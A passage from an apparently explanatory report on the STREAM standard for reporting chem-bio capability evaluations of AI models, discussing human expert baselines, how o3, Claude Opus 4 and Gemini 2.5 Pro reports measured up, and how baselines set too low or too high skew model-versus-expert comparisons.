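| Human scores | An average or similar figure | Margin of error, and any differences from the model's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources | Incentives, and time spent on a typical question |
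| Scorers | Qualifications and affiliations | Number and recruitment |
| Scoring | Instructions, and whether it was blind | Scorers per answer, and how they settled disagreements |
| Agreement | Whether it was high | A suitable statistic |

If a language model does the scoring, the report names it and states whether anyone checked it against human scorers or another automated grader. These details have to appear in the report even if the benchmark's original paper gives them.

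No STREAM criterion directly covers whether the same people scored the human and model answers. A developer that used different scorers should report this among the differences between the two tests, but could easily overlook it. A version of STREAM for open-ended tasks should include a separate criterion for this, because a small difference in how severely the scorers grade can reverse a close result.

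A developer can also leave out a human baseline if it explains why and offers another comparison. Cost, legal limits and safety are acceptable reasons, and so is evidence that models already far exceed experts. That last reason depends on the quality of older baselines. If the experts in them had too little time or lost points for short answers, the new report will also understate how well experts perform.

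McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing a new model only with other models can have a "ratcheting" effect, in which a dangerous level of ability comes to look normal as the comparison models improve.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could satisfy every criterion by describing a badly designed test in full.

### How three developers' reports compared

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM, a standard they helped write, to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finishing them. The model reports came out before STREAM did, so the developers couldn't have been following it.

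The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for its best-documented test. The Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the Gemini report met 5 of 19. OpenAI's reporting on its long-form questions about biological risk, which are closer to the tasks in a written baseline, met 8 of 22.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory procedures, but none reported everything a reader would need to judge whether its model was ahead of the experts. OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals for their models, while Google gave confidence intervals but no expert scores.

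The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed progress but not whether the model had reached expert level. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from three other publications. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests, and on the other three the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

That result is much more worrying than an improvement on the previous version, but one of the comparisons is unfair. On the virology test, the experts had to identify every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier version and 44% on the harder one. Its predecessor, o1, scored 59% and 35%, so the easier version did not show o3's improvement. The two versions also had slightly different questions, but a 15-point lead over experts on this test could come entirely from the format.

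These reports are from 2025, and newer ones may be better. Reed and colleagues already had the impression that developers were reporting more detail over time.

### Baselines that are too low or too high

McCaslin and colleagues warn that a human test with too little time, poor tools or weak incentives can make a model look too dangerous.

A baseline that is too low exaggerates a model's lead over typical experts, and one that is too high can hide it. Suppose a model scores 55% on a set of open-ended questions where virologists would typically score 50%. Virologists tested in a hurry and without internet access might score 40%, which would make the model's lead look like 15 points instead of 5. The people who wrote the questions might score 80%, and a developer who used them as the baseline could conclude that the model is far below expert level, even though it outscores a typical virologist.

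Whether it is worse for a human baseline to be too low or too high depends on what the developer wants to show. One of STREAM's invented sample texts uses a baseline to rule out danger. In it, undergraduates in science and technology score 60% on a test of laboratory problems, and a model that scores below 60% is judged to lack expert-level skill. A model above 60% only needs more testing. A baseline that is too low would therefore lead to unnecessary tests, but one that is too high could clear a dangerous model. If the undergraduates secretly used a chatbot and scored 75%, a model scoring 70% would pass as safe.

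A baseline that is too low is the bigger problem for a developer trying to show that a model has reached a dangerous level, because it could lead to safeguards that block biologists from getting ordinary help with their work. Relying on several kinds of evidence reduces this risk. In another of STREAM's sample texts, for example, a model moves to a higher risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions, only one of which is scoring above the expert average on two or more benchmarks.

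A model's test conditions can change the result of a comparison as much as the experts' conditions can. Elsewhere in the sample texts, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%, and a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions. If both took the same test, the experts would lead by 14.7 points, with a margin of error of about 11.5. But with additional software, more computing power and the best of five attempts counted, the model averages 63.7%, slightly ahead of the experts.

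Comparing the best of a model's five attempts with experts' answers is unfair when testing whether the model knows as much as an expert. It is more reasonable when estimating what a malicious user could get out of the model, because that user can also try five times. The user would still have to recognize the best answer, which a novice may be unable to do. A report could therefore give both the model's average and its best result, and state which one it compares with the experts.

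### From an expert score back to its writers and scorers

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models' scores on open-ended questions with experts' scores. Its PhD-level writers scored only 38% in biology, possibly because the questions are hard even for specialists, in which case a model scoring 50% really is better at answering them. Some writers may instead have answered questions outside their own field, which a specialist would answer better. The scoring may also have favored long answers, which would explain part of the model's lead.

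Comparing scientists' scores inside and outside their specialties would test whether they scored low because the questions fell outside their expertise. Having scorers mark human and model answers of the same length would test whether length affected the scores. If the experts' scores barely changed in either case, the questions would probably just be hard.

OpenAI's 2026 comparison of ChatGPT with physicians is easier to trace. The announcement gives the physicians' time and resources, details included in STREAM's reporting standards, though these weren't designed for health advice. Lack of time or reference material therefore probably doesn't explain why the physicians lost. But the announcement lacks the information about blinding noted earlier, which is one of STREAM's minimum requirements.
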